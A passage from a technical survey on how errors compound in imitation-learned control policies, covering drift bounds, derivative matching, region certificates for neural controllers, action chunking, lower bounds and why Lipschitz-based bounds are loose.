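For linear policies, L_e is the size of the difference between the two policies' gains, the numbers or matrices that multiply the state. *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) notes that matching the controller's derivative is enough in the linear case, because the derivative is the gain.

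The next table varies L_e in the running example with ε_c fixed at 0.01.

| L_e | Growth factor | Drift bound after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 11.8 |

The policy u = −(0.7 − L_e)x + 0.01 attains every value in the last column. The bound levels off only if L_e is below (1 − L)/b, which is 0.5 here. The copied policy can therefore be less accurate when the clean loop contracts strongly.

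The factor can also be too large, because L_e does not depend on the sign of the error. The policy u = −0.9x corrects more strongly than the clean policy. Its L_e is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.7, but the closed loop's Lipschitz constant is 0.3.

### Training on derivatives

If L_e determines whether drift grows, an imitator should match the expert's derivative as well as its actions. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds the mismatch in derivatives, measured at states from the expert's own runs, to the training loss. The number of derivatives needed depends on how the expert's loop responds to action errors. In a contracting loop, the largest drift is proportional to ε, and under the paper's theory the imitator then needs to match the first derivative. If drift shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero, matching the actions is enough.

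The theory was tested on a ten-dimensional system whose drift limit could be set to 5ε^ν for different values of ν. It predicts that copying only actions works for ν above 1, also copying first derivatives works for ν above 1/2, and adding second derivatives works for ν above 1/3. Performance began to deteriorate around these values.

On simulated walking and running tasks with 300-step episodes, imitation that also matched the expert's first derivatives nearly matched or exceeded DAgger and DART, two methods that collect extra data. DAgger queries the expert for the right action at states the learner has reached, so it measures the policy error directly on the perturbed trajectory. DART perturbs the expert during data collection. Derivative matching needs the expert's derivatives or estimates of them, but it doesn't need to query the expert or run a simulator during training.

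The continuous-time drift bound by Cheng and colleagues has the same form, since its growth rate is

β = L_s + L_a·L_π* + L_a·L_e.

Here L_s is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state, L_π* is that of the expert policy, and L_a again corresponds to b. The sum L_s + L_a·L_π* is an upper bound on the clean loop's rate Λ. The formula's last term comes from the policy error.

Their training loss does not control all of L_e. Matching the rate at which the expert's actions change reduces the slope of the policy error only in the direction the expert was moving. The theorem assumes that L_e bounds the error's slope at every point on the line between the expert's state and the learner's. A robot that drifts sideways off the demonstrated path enters states where the loss did not penalize the slope in the direction of the drift. The running example from x = 0 is an extreme case because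 the expert never moves, so neither policy's action changes and the constant policy incurs no extra penalty. Starting from x = 1, the expert does move, and the same policy would incur a penalty.

The measured gains are still large when data are scarce. Cheng and colleagues trained imitators on 10,000 recorded expert steps for each of three simulated robots. The table gives average scores over five training runs, without and with the extra loss, where 100 is roughly expert performance. A flow policy generates an action by gradually transforming random noise.

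| Robot | Deterministic policy | Gaussian policy | Flow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21.5 → 67.3 | 57.5 → 93.1 | 72.2 → 97.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.4 → 5.7 | 2.8 → 16.2 | 11.4 → 17.9 |
| Walker2d | 26.7 → 91.1 | 46.4 → 91.6 | 89.8 → 91.5 |

They also added the method to four algorithms that learn from recorded data with rewards. Across 50 navigation and manipulation tasks, the algorithms' average scores rose from 23–35 to 30–44. In these tests the method also changed how the algorithms estimate value, so the imitation results are better evidence about the loss. With full-sized datasets for the simulated robots, most gains were small.

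The comparison with LipsNet, a network design that limits the policy's own Lipschitz constant, bears directly on L_e. LipsNet left the average score on nine small-data tasks at 14.7, the same as the unmodified algorithm, while the new method reached 45.8. Cheng and colleagues attribute LipsNet's result to its limited ability to fit the data. The drift bound also gives a reason not to expect much from smoothness alone. The constant policy has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but its L_e is 0.7 because it fails to copy the slope that kept the system stable.

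The experiments measured scores and the size of action changes, not L_e or the distance between trajectories, so they support the theorem only indirectly. Matching derivatives on the expert's states also doesn't by itself ensure a match at nearby states, even with more data along the same path. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) relies on both policies being smooth to extend the match to those states. If the expert switches abruptly from one rule to another and the learner misses the switch, the loop can become unstable.

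### Certificates at logged states

Per-step certificates have the same gap when engineers check them only at states logged in test runs. For example, the camera certificate by Huang and colleagues uses stored scenes from clean runs, so it bounds the action error only on the clean trajectory. Once the perturbed run drifts, it reaches unchecked states, and the certified bound can no longer be used as ε together with the clean loop's L.

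*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) certifies robustness one state at a time. The paper acknowledges that, because each episode starts at random, it is impractical to guarantee that every possible trajectory passes only through certified states. It compares this to image classification, where many methods can in practice guarantee robustness only on a particular test set.

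*AURA* (2026) gives robot policies a compact memory. Its theorem requires worst-case errors over all reachable states, but its "certification" estimates related quantities by sampling the states that the policy visits. The paper calls these estimates diagnostics and does not claim a formal guarantee.

Certifying a larger radius at each logged state can cover some of the missing states. If the sensor error is at most s and the certificate covers observation changes up to ρ, then any true state within ρ − s of a logged state lies inside the certified radius, and so does its faulty reading. The actions chosen from the true state and from the faulty reading are each within the certified amount of the logged action, so they differ by at most twice that amount.

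In the running example with s = 0.1, however, doubling the certified amount gives 1.4ρ, which allows a drift of up to 2.8ρ. This always exceeds the covered distance of ρ − 0.1, so the method proves nothing about the loop, even though its actual drift stays below 0.14.

Reward certificates handle unvisited states differently. *CROP* (2021) certifies both actions and reward. According to Li and colleagues, it certifies actions by averaging each action's estimated value over random noise added to the state, which makes the average Lipschitz. The reward bound applies to whatever states an attacked run reaches, but it does not provide an ε for the drift bound.

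### Certificates over a region

To justify the clean loop's L, the error bound has to cover a region that the perturbed run provably stays in. The proof that the run stays there uses the error bound, which holds only inside the region, so it proceeds by induction. Suppose the policy error is at most ε at every state within a distance r of the clean trajectory, and the drift bound for the whole episode is at most r. The run starts inside this region. If it has stayed inside so far, every action error has been at most ε, so the drift bound places the next state inside as well. Pfrommer and colleagues prove a more general version for any loop in which bounded action errors cause bounded drift.

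The constant policy fails this test for every r. Its error within r of zero reaches 0.01 + 0.7r, so the drift bound is 0.02 + 1.4r, which exceeds r. With L_e = 0.2, the drift bound is 0.02 + 0.4r, and any tube with r of at least about 0.033 passes.

The largest error over a region can be computed for small networks, such as some that are trained to imitate model predictive control. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next few steps, which can take too long on a fast system, so engineers train a network to imitate the solutions. In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) find the largest difference between the controller and the network with a mixed-integer linear program, which optimises over continuous and yes/no variables together. The program can find this maximum exactly because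 the controller and a network built from max(0, z) both consist of linear pieces.

If that largest error is below a threshold, the state stays in the region and converges to a neighbourhood of the target. The state converges to the target itself if the error's Lipschitz constant near the target meets a separate condition, which plays the same role as L_e < (1 − L)/b.

Fabiani and Goulart tested six arrangements of two to four masses connected by springs. The largest errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283, all below their thresholds, which ranged from 0.47 to 1.78. Two of the six networks failed the Lipschitz condition, one with a constant of 1.49 against a limit of 0.14, but their control cost was on average within about one part in 100,000 of the original controller's. Failing such a test therefore does not mean a controller is unstable.

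The most direct use of a region certificate is for a power converter. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) designed a controller that tolerates any action disturbance of up to 0.1 throughout its operating region. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to imitate it, using 5,000 sampled states. The network's largest error over the region was 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the network keeps current and voltage within their limits from every starting state in the region, and the converter settles close to its target. Checking the error only at the 5,000 samples would not have guaranteed this, because the error could have been larger between them.

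A region certificate also removes the need to know L_e. Schwan and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant of a network's error can be large, especially when the network has more parameters than it needs. For example, a policy error of 0.01·cos(100x) never exceeds 0.01, but its Lipschitz constant is 1. In the running example from x = 0, the bound on drift after 30 steps is about 3,800 when computed with L + b·L_e = 1.5, but 0.02 when computed from the error bound over the whole region.

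Finding the largest error can be slow even for small networks. Fabiani and Goulart's networks had 41 to 73 neurons, and the calculation took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop. The time depends strongly on the number of control inputs. Adding a second input to their two-mass system raised it from 13 seconds to nearly four minutes. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) aims to make the same kind of calculation feasible for larger problems.

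## Systems in which drift does grow exponentially

Lower bounds from imitation learning give systems in which a policy fits the expert's demonstrations closely and its drift still grows exponentially. The exponential is therefore not just an artefact of the proof for such policies. The scalar system that attains the drift bound is not enough to show this, because it needs both a growth factor above 1 and an actuator that errs in the same direction at every step, and a policy trained to copy a competent expert might never combine the two.

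### A learner whose drift doubles

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the plane. The next state is s + a, so each action is a displacement. The expert starts at (0, 0) and always takes the action (0, 1), so it moves straight up through (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on. The learner also moves up by 1 at every step, but it moves sideways by ε plus its distance from the nearest demonstrated state.

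On the demonstrated states that distance is zero, so the learner plays (ε, 1) and its error is exactly ε. In its own run, the first action moves it ε sideways. It is now ε from the demonstrated states, so the second action moves it another 2ε, to 3ε, and the third takes it to 7ε. Each step doubles the sideways position and adds ε, so the drift after t steps is exactly ε(2^t − 1).

This attains the drift bound with L = 2 and b = 1 at every step. Here L is L̂, the Lipschitz constant of the learner's loop. The expert's loop has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but its bound requires the action error to stay within ε at the states the learner reaches, and that error is 2^t·ε after t steps.

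In the example, the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in both the state and the action, and the learner's policy also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The existing gap therefore carries over unchanged, and the policy's reaction adds at most the same amount again, so no system that meets these assumptions can have a growth factor above 2.

The reward at each step is 1 minus the sideways distance. Over H steps, the expert collects H and the learner collects ε(2^H − H − 1) less, which equals the bound on summed drift for L = 2. With ε = 0.001, the loss is about 1 after ten steps and over 1,000 after twenty. The loss after twenty steps can exceed the expert's total of 20 because the reward has no lower bound. If the reward could not fall below zero, the learner would lose at most 1 per step, and the exponential growth in the loss would soon stop.

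The doubling also depends on how the robot receives commands. Under absolute position control, the action is the position the robot should move to, so the next state is roughly a instead of s + a. An old displacement then affects the next state only through the policy's reaction to it. With a policy constant of 1, the drift grows by at most ε per step, so Lazzati and colleagues give a total loss of order H²ε in a footnote, quadratic in the horizon H.

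A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns one badly chosen learner. A policy that always plays (0, 1) fits the same demonstrations perfectly and never drifts, so the example does not prove that any training method would choose the bad policy.

### Acting on older observations

Many robot policies now predict a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and execute several of them before using a new observation. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this slows the worst-case growth. If the policy executes k actions at a time, the loss is at most of order (k + 1)^{H/k}·ε. They prove the same bound for a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation k steps old.

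For the delayed policy, the reaction depends on the drift k steps earlier:

e_{t+1} ≤ e_t + e_{t−k} + ε.

For the chunked policy, all k actions depend on the state at the start of the chunk. If the drift there is e_s, each of the k steps adds at most e_s + ε, so

e_{s+k} ≤ (k + 1)e_s + kε.

One chunk therefore multiplies the old drift by k + 1, whereas k separate decisions could multiply it by 2^k. Starting from zero, the drift after H/k chunks is at most ε[(k + 1)^{H/k} − 1]. The sideways learner reaches this bound if every action in its chunk follows the same rule, so the bound can't be improved for chunked policies under these assumptions.

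The table gives the sideways learner's drift after 100 steps as a multiple of ε. That multiple would be 1.3 × 10^30 with fresh observations and one action at a time.

| k | k actions at a time | Observations k steps old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 4.7 × 10^7 |
| 20 | 4.1 × 10^6 | 1.4 × 10^5 |

The delayed policy drifts less because all its observations are k steps old, while a chunked policy acts on observations that are about half as old on average. Lazzati and colleagues note that their bound for delayed policies is not tight. For a fixed k, drift still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.27 per step for chunks of ten. The growth becomes polynomial only if k is a fixed fraction of the episode. If the whole episode is a single chunk, the drift is Hε.

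The result assumes that the policy predicts every action in the chunk to within ε, even those furthest ahead. It also assumes that gaps don't grow under the dynamics alone. The running example violates the second assumption. Its dynamics are 1.2x + u, and the policy can't respond to a gap until the chunk ends, so an existing gap grows by a fifth at every step of the chunk.

### Success rates on robot tasks

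Lazzati and colleagues tested these ways of running a policy on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained networks to predict 20 actions and ran the same networks in three ways.

| How the policy ran | Average success |
|---|---|
| One action per observation | 68.9% |
| Ten actions per observation | 89.2% |
| One action at a time, from an observation five steps old | 94.0% |

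The delayed and single-step policies both make a decision at every step, so the delayed policy's advantage can't come from making fewer decisions. That fits the recursion, in which using an older observation slows the growth. But these results are success rates, not measurements of drift, and pauses in human behaviour could also explain them. A person opening a drawer often pauses at the handle before pulling. The current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, so a single-step policy can't reproduce it reliably. An observation from before the pause can help a policy do so.

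This effect is large enough to appear without drift. On held-out demonstrations, where the expert's states are the only inputs, the networks predicted actions best from observations ten steps old. There is also some evidence from π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. Running one action at a time, it succeeded in 91–97% of attempts on three other Libero task sets, while the single-step policies that Lazzati and colleagues trained scored 58–63%. They suspect that part of the difference arises because pauses were removed from π0.5's training data.

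Pauses do not fully explain the benefit of chunking. Across the 90 tasks, that benefit had little correlation with how much a delay improved prediction. In several tasks chunking helped considerably even though the single-step policy already predicted the expert's actions about as well. Smaller drift could account for this, but so could a third effect, which is that a chunked policy combines many different predictors, as an ensemble does. In Tool Hang, a precise assembly task from the Robomimic benchmark, the success rate was 28.0% for single-step policies, 51.6% for delayed ones and 75.2% for chunked ones. Choosing a random delay at every step raised the delayed result to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunked policies also benefit from combining predictors.

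The success rates rule out growth anywhere near the worst case. These robots take 20 actions per second, so if drift doubled at every step, an error of one millionth would grow to about 1 within a second. Yet the single-step policies completed more than two thirds of their attempts, in episodes of up to 400 steps. Their feedback must have corrected most deviations, or at least amplified them far more slowly than the theorem allows.

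Lazzati and colleagues also checked how realistic the dynamics s + a are. In one recorded Robomimic demonstration, adding the position and action from three steps earlier predicted the next position of the robot's hand well. The rare exceptions mostly involved contact with objects. This supports the model of the arm, but it does not test whether a trained network has a Lipschitz constant as low as 1.

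### Exponential drift in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues answer the objection that the learner was badly chosen. Their lower bound covers all methods that learn only from demonstrations, even those that know the reward, as long as the resulting policy is "simple". A policy is simple if it uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds does not depend on the state.

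They construct a family of systems for which n demonstrations are enough to fit the expert to within an error of order ε_n. But whatever method produces the simple policy, the family contains a system on which its expected loss, compared with the expert, is at least a constant times

min{1.05^H·ε_n, 1/(M·L_π²)}.

Here L_π bounds the learner's Lipschitz constant, and M bounds how fast its slope can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps, 132 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. The second term caps the loss, and this cap is lower when M is larger.

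All the systems in the family are exponentially stable, both without control and under the expert's control. This means that t steps after a disturbance, its effect is at most Cρ^t times its original size, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. Stability in these two cases does not guarantee stability when the learner controls the system, because the learner's feedback differs from both.

#### Two systems that look the same

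The proof centers on a pair of linear systems with state variables p and q. For one choice of their parameter, the equations are as follows.

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.4p + 0.6q + u₁ | −0.6p + 0.2q + u₂ |
| System 2 | −0.9p + 0.6q + u₁ | 0.2q + u₂ |

Without control, both systems settle to zero. In system 1, the factor 1.4 alone would make p grow, but the coupling between p and q prevents this.

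In this part of the state space, every demonstration has p = 0. The expert plays u₁ = −0.6q and u₂ = 0 in both systems, which cancels the effect of q on p and lets q shrink to a fifth of its value at every step. The demonstrations from the two systems are therefore identical, and they contain no information about how the expert would respond if p were not zero. In that case, the expert in system 1 would add −1.4p to u₁, while the expert in system 2 would add 0.9p.

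Suppose the learner copies the demonstrated response to q and adds a response a·p of its own. The next p is then (1.4 + a)p in system 1 and (−0.9 + a)p in system 2. p shrinks only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4 in system 1 and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system 2, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the size of p grow by 15% per step in either system, or about 1,080-fold in 50 steps.

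Ignoring p doesn't work either, because the copied response to q has removed the coupling that kept system 1 stable, so p would grow by 40% per step. The learner would have been safe if it had done nothing, but then it would not have imitated the expert.

Simchowitz and colleagues push p away from zero by adding a second region, where half the episodes start. There the expert's action depends on an unknown nonlinear function, which the learner can estimate only to within about ε_n. The resulting error shifts p by about ε_n, and the learner's feedback then amplifies the shift. A learner could avoid this growth by departing from the expert's response to q, but that would itself incur a loss at least on the order of the cap.

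#### Why unknown dynamics matter

If the learner knew which of the two systems it was controlling, it could choose a suitable value of a. More generally, a learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to policies that stabilise them, although finding such policies may take a lot of computation. The lower bound therefore comes from the learner's not knowing the dynamics, and it does not apply to an engineer who has an accurate simulator and can check the closed loop before deployment.

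Simchowitz and colleagues tested ordinary behaviour cloning, which fits the expert's actions by supervised learning, on a system built for the proof. As training went on, the learned policy did worse in its own runs, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and in the end random actions did better than every learned policy.

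#### Which policies escape

A scalar example shows why the restriction to simple policies matters. Let the dynamics be 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, with the sign unknown, and let the initial error be 0.01. Near zero a smooth policy behaves like u = kx, so the error grows by a factor of at least 1.2 per step for one of the two signs. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that avoid this growth:

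- A policy that depends on time can alternate between −1.2x and 1.2x. If the first guess is wrong, the error rises to 0.024, and the next action removes it completely.
- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first transition and then cancel the error.
- A random policy can choose between the two actions at every step. Each choice has an even chance of removing the error and otherwise multiplies it by 2.4.
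- A policy that is not smooth can switch between the two actions according to how far the state is from zero. The bands in which it switches become ever narrower near zero, and the error disappears within a few steps.

With the random policy, the average error still grows by a fifth at every step, because a few runs have enormous errors. But if no run can lose more than 1, the expected loss at any one step never exceeds about 0.025. This policy is not simple, because the size of its random action depends on the state.

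Widely used robot policies have some of the same properties. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and its randomness can depend on the state. A chunked policy acts on past observations. In the experiments, diffusion policies drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved them further.

None of this is enough when the dynamics are unstable without control, even if the expert stabilises the system. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound there of order 2^H·ε_n, up to a constant cap, for every policy, including random ones and those with memory. The proof needs enough state variables for the error to have many possible directions, and 37 are sufficient for 50 steps and 61 for 1,000.

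### Longer chunks and noisy demonstrations

These lower bounds leave two ways to avoid exponential growth when learning from demonstrations alone. If the dynamics are stable without control, a different kind of policy may be enough, but if they are unstable, the data have to change. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves upper bounds for both cases. The error at each step is the sum of the squared differences in state and action between the learner and the expert, capped at 1, and the bounds apply to the total over the episode.

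For stable dynamics, Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks keep this trajectory error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on the length of the episode. Lazzati and colleagues find that chunking only slows the exponential growth, but their assumptions differ. In the dynamics s + a, an old displacement never fades, and every action in the sideways learner's chunk repeats the same reaction to it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the dynamics gradually shrink the displacement. They also assume that the chunk consists of the actions a policy would take in a simulated system that it stabilises, so later actions differ less and less between nearby starting states.

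Suppose that disturbances shrink by a factor of ρ per step in both the real and the simulated system, and that the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π. A gap at the start of a chunk of ℓ actions is then multiplied by at most

ρ^ℓ + ℓ·L_π·ρ^{ℓ−1}

by the end. With ρ = 0.8 and L_π = 2, the factor is 2.8 for a single action, stays above 1 up to ℓ = 16 and is about 0.98 at ℓ = 17. Beyond that length, every chunk reduces the drift left over from earlier ones. The simulated system doesn't have to match the real one for this part of the argument, but the assumption that a trained network behaves as if it contained such a simulation is a strong one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation.

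To benefit from chunking, the robot has to execute the chunk as well as predict it. On Tool Hang, with full state information and a deterministic expert, executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while the number of predicted actions had only a limited effect. In that task, a low-level controller moves the arm to the commanded position, so the system the policy controls is stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse.

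For unstable dynamics, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in half of the demonstrations but record the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the system in the same directions as action errors would, so the data contain the expert's corrections. The trajectory error is then at most proportional to the episode length times the error on the combined noisy and noise-free data, if the expert's closed loop is stable and the dynamics and policies are smooth.

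In the running example from x = 0, noise that moved the state to 0.1 would reveal the constant policy's error. The expert's action there is −0.07, so the policy's output of 0.01 is off by 0.08.

Recording the noisy actions instead would teach the learner to reproduce the noise. On HalfCheetah, imitating noisy actions was disastrous. With the intended actions as labels, even noise of about 0.4 per action coordinate, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved performance. The results were similar to those of DAgger and DART, although the method collects all its data before training and never uses the learner's own runs.

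### How much drift explains in practice

If chunking works mainly by limiting drift, reducing drift another way should make long chunks unnecessary. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated furniture task in which a robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into the table top and screws it in. The policies received the two latest images, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them.

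With human demonstrations, success was highest when the robot executed an intermediate number of actions at a time. With a scripted expert whose actions depended only on the current and previous states, executing one action at a time was best. Adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script made longer execution better again. The same difference between human and memoryless experts appeared in three other tasks.

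With the memoryless expert, executing one action at a time worked best, which suggests that frequent feedback corrected more errors than it caused. If the policies' feedback had strongly amplified drift, executing one action at a time should have been a poor choice even with this expert.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce drift directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, executing four actions at a time was best, as the drift explanation would predict. With 200 or more, this advantage disappeared, and using 1,000 made little further difference. They also ran three rounds of a method similar to DAgger, in which a person marks the point where a run starts to fail and the expert takes over from there. This shifted the best execution length slightly for the memoryless expert and not noticeably for the one with hidden pauses. The corrections fixed missed insertions,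 but the robot still repeated its alignment movements without moving on.

These findings conflict with the Tool Hang result, where longer execution helped even though the expert was deterministic and used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons: Zhang and colleagues trained on at most 100 demonstrations in that experiment, and their expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the successful runs could make the remaining demonstrations depend on information the learner doesn't have. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet. The effect of data quantity fits the drift bound, since more demonstrations reduce ε and can also make the learner's feedback more accurate around the expert's path.

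Giving the policy a longer history had a larger effect than either attempt to reduce drift. With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with hidden pauses, policies that received 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy with two images executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best result rose from 75% with two images and eight actions to 90% with eight images and two actions. The robot results come from only 20 attempts each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

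## Why the bound is usually loose

The sideways learner reaches the drift bound because its reaction adds to the existing drift at every step, by as much as its Lipschitz constant permits. A working controller reduces the existing drift instead, and the bound can exceed its real drift by many orders of magnitude. This excess has five sources. Four come from how the constant is calculated, so a better analysis of the same system can reduce them. The fifth is the assumption that all errors push the same way, which can be dropped only if more is known about the errors.

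### Adding up the constants of the parts

The true L of a neural control loop is rarely available, so papers often use the composed constant L_x + b·L_π. This is an upper estimate of L because a change in the current state affects the next state directly through the dynamics, by at most L_x per unit of distance, and also through the action, by at most b·L_π per unit.

In the running example, this gives 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, while the true L is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Feedback is meant to produce that subtraction, but a Lipschitz constant measures only the size of a reaction, not its direction. With ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the composed constant gives a bound of about 4,200, while the true L gives a bound of 0.02. Stronger feedback makes the mismatch worse. The policy u = −1.2x would cancel any deviation in a single step, so L would be 0, but the composed constant would rise to 2.4.

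Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026), in *SD-DPC*, prove a drift bound with this constant and call it conservative over long horizons. Their method learns policies that are short formulas. One three-term formula brings a Van der Pol oscillator to rest. Without control, the oscillator would settle into a permanent cycle around an unstable rest point. The formula is simple enough for a proof that every trajectory of the continuous-time loop converges to rest as long as the actuator stays within its limits.

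Near the rest point, the oscillator's own dynamics add the velocity to the acceleration, and the policy subtracts 2.9 times the velocity. The net effect is damping, but the composed constant counts both terms as growth. Over one control step of 0.1 seconds, the dynamics at the rest point alone require an L_x of at least 1.1 and an action gain of at least 0.105. The certified L_π is 16.0, so the composed constant is at least 2.8. After 50 steps, the length of the test runs, the drift bound is about 10^22 times bε.

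A tighter estimate of the policy's Lipschitz constant would not help much. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa found a steepest slope of 9.4 on a dense grid of states, and using it in place of 16.0 still gives a factor of about 10^16.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe the same loss as treating the controller like an adversary. Their example has two state variables and a linear policy:

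dp/dt = −2p + q, dq/dt = p − 2q + u, with u = −3p − 3q.

The system is stable even without control, and the policy makes it converge faster. The task is to find a box around the origin that the state can never leave. Suppose the analysis keeps only the range of actions the policy can output somewhere in the box. At the upper edge for q, that range includes the strong upward push that the policy applies only at the lower edge. This push would drive the state out, so no box passes the test.

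If the analysis computes the range of actions separately for each edge, it can verify any box whose half-width in p is between 0.5 and 1.25 times its half-width in q. Substituting the formula for u into the dynamics first, so that terms can cancel, raises the upper limit to 2.5.

Another way to avoid the problem is to change the reference trajectory. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) calls the closed-loop constant difficult to capture and compares the real system with an undisturbed copy that receives the same actions. The policy then drops out of the comparison, leaving only L_x. In the running example, the gap between the two systems can reach 1.87 after 20 steps with errors of 0.01. This gap differs from state drift because the copy repeats the real system's actions instead of following the policy from its own state.

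### An unsuitable norm

Even the exact L can be misleading if the norm does not suit the system. Take a closed loop with the matrix

(0.9, 1)
(0, 0.9)

so that (p, q) moves to (0.9p + q, 0.9q). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, and the system is stable. In straight-line distance, however, L is about 1.53, and the drift bound after 50 steps is 3.2 × 10^9 times bε. A constant error of size bε in the second coordinate actually settles at about 100 times bε. No other pattern of errors does much worse: the largest possible drift after 50 steps is about 99 times bε, and it never exceeds about 103 times.

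The bound is so large because it assumes that the gap grows by the worst-case factor at every step. The gap that grows by a factor of 1.53 in one step also changes direction, so it grows by only 1.36 in the next step and 1.22 in the one after. It shrinks from the tenth step on.

A change of units can fix this, as it did for the similar map in the maximum norm. Multiplying the values of q by ten turns the matrix into (0.9, 0.1), (0, 0.9). The constant falls to 0.951, so the drift has a ceiling. But an error in the second coordinate is ten times as large in the new units, so the ceiling is 10bε/(1 − 0.951), or about 206bε. Converting the result back to the original units adds no further factor, because distances in the old units are never larger than in the new ones.

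| Factor applied to q | L | Bound after 50 steps, in original units | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 3.2 × 10^9 bε | none |
| 5 | 1.006 | 287bε | none |
| 10 | 0.951 | 189bε | 206bε |
| 100 | 0.905 | 1,046bε | 1,053bε |

A factor of about 10 is close to the best choice. Larger factors bring L nearer to 0.9, but the conversion then loosens the bound more than the smaller L tightens it. No norm can bring L below 0.9, because L is always at least the size of the largest eigenvalue. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) explains that finding weights that achieve a given constant for a linear map is a standard convex optimisation problem.

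For a nonlinear loop, one set of weights may not work everywhere, so researchers also use a norm that varies with the state, called a Riemannian metric. Davydov and Bullo note that every system with an exponentially stable rest point is contracting in some such metric throughout the region from which it converges to that point. Finding such a metric is difficult.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains one network as the controller and another as the metric. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, less than ten minutes of training produced both networks and a region in which the closed loop provably contracts. The method verifies the whole region by checking 2^n corner cases, or 1,024 for ten variables. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025)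 also checks a learned controller in a learned metric, and notes that a metric that is the same at every state is sometimes enough.

A contraction proof of this kind bounds the drift, but converting that bound from the proof's metric to ordinary distance can still loosen it. If the metric weights some directions or places 100 times as heavily as others, the bound in ordinary distance can be up to 100 times as large.

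### The worst state's rate at every step

A trajectory may pass the most unstable state only briefly, but a global L applies that state's rate to every step.

For example, dx/dt = sin x describes a heavily damped pendulum, where x is its angle from upright. Gaps between trajectories grow like e^t near the top and shrink like e^{−t} near the bottom. The slope of sin x has a maximum size of 1, so Λ = 1. Suppose the pendulum starts about 0.0135 radians from upright and a motor adds a small constant error ε to its velocity, with b = 1.

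| Time | Continuous drift bound | Actual drift for small ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 147ε | 74ε |
| 10 | 22,025ε | 2.0ε |
| 15 | 3.3 million ε | 1.0ε |

Until the pendulum reaches horizontal at time 5, the bound is within a factor of about two of the actual drift. The pendulum then moves into the stable half of its range, and the drift it built up near the top disappears, but the bound keeps growing at the rate that was accurate at the start.

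Replacing L with the Jacobian of the closed-loop map (its matrix of partial derivatives) at each state on the trajectory captures the actual rates. By step H, a small displacement after step k has been multiplied by each later Jacobian in turn. Multiplying the Jacobians' norms accounts for stable and unstable stretches, like the product formula for constants that change from step to step. Taking the norm of the matrix product instead also accounts for changes of direction. In the two-coordinate example, the matrix's 50th power has norm 0.29, whereas raising the matrix's norm to the 50th power gives 1.7 × 10^9.

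#### The exact formula

In continuous time, the Alekseev–Gröbner formula gives the drift exactly. It dates from work by Wolfgang Gröbner in 1960 and V. M. Alekseev in 1961. Jentzen, Lindner and Pušnik (2018), in *On the Alekseev-Gröbner formula in Banach spaces*, prove a version that also covers systems with infinitely many state variables. For clean and perturbed trajectories from the same start, it is

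x̃(t) − x(t) = ∫₀ᵗ Φ(t, s) E(s) ds.

Here E(s) is the extra velocity that the action error causes at time s:

E(s) = g(x̃(s), π(x̃(s)) + d(s)) − G(x̃(s)).

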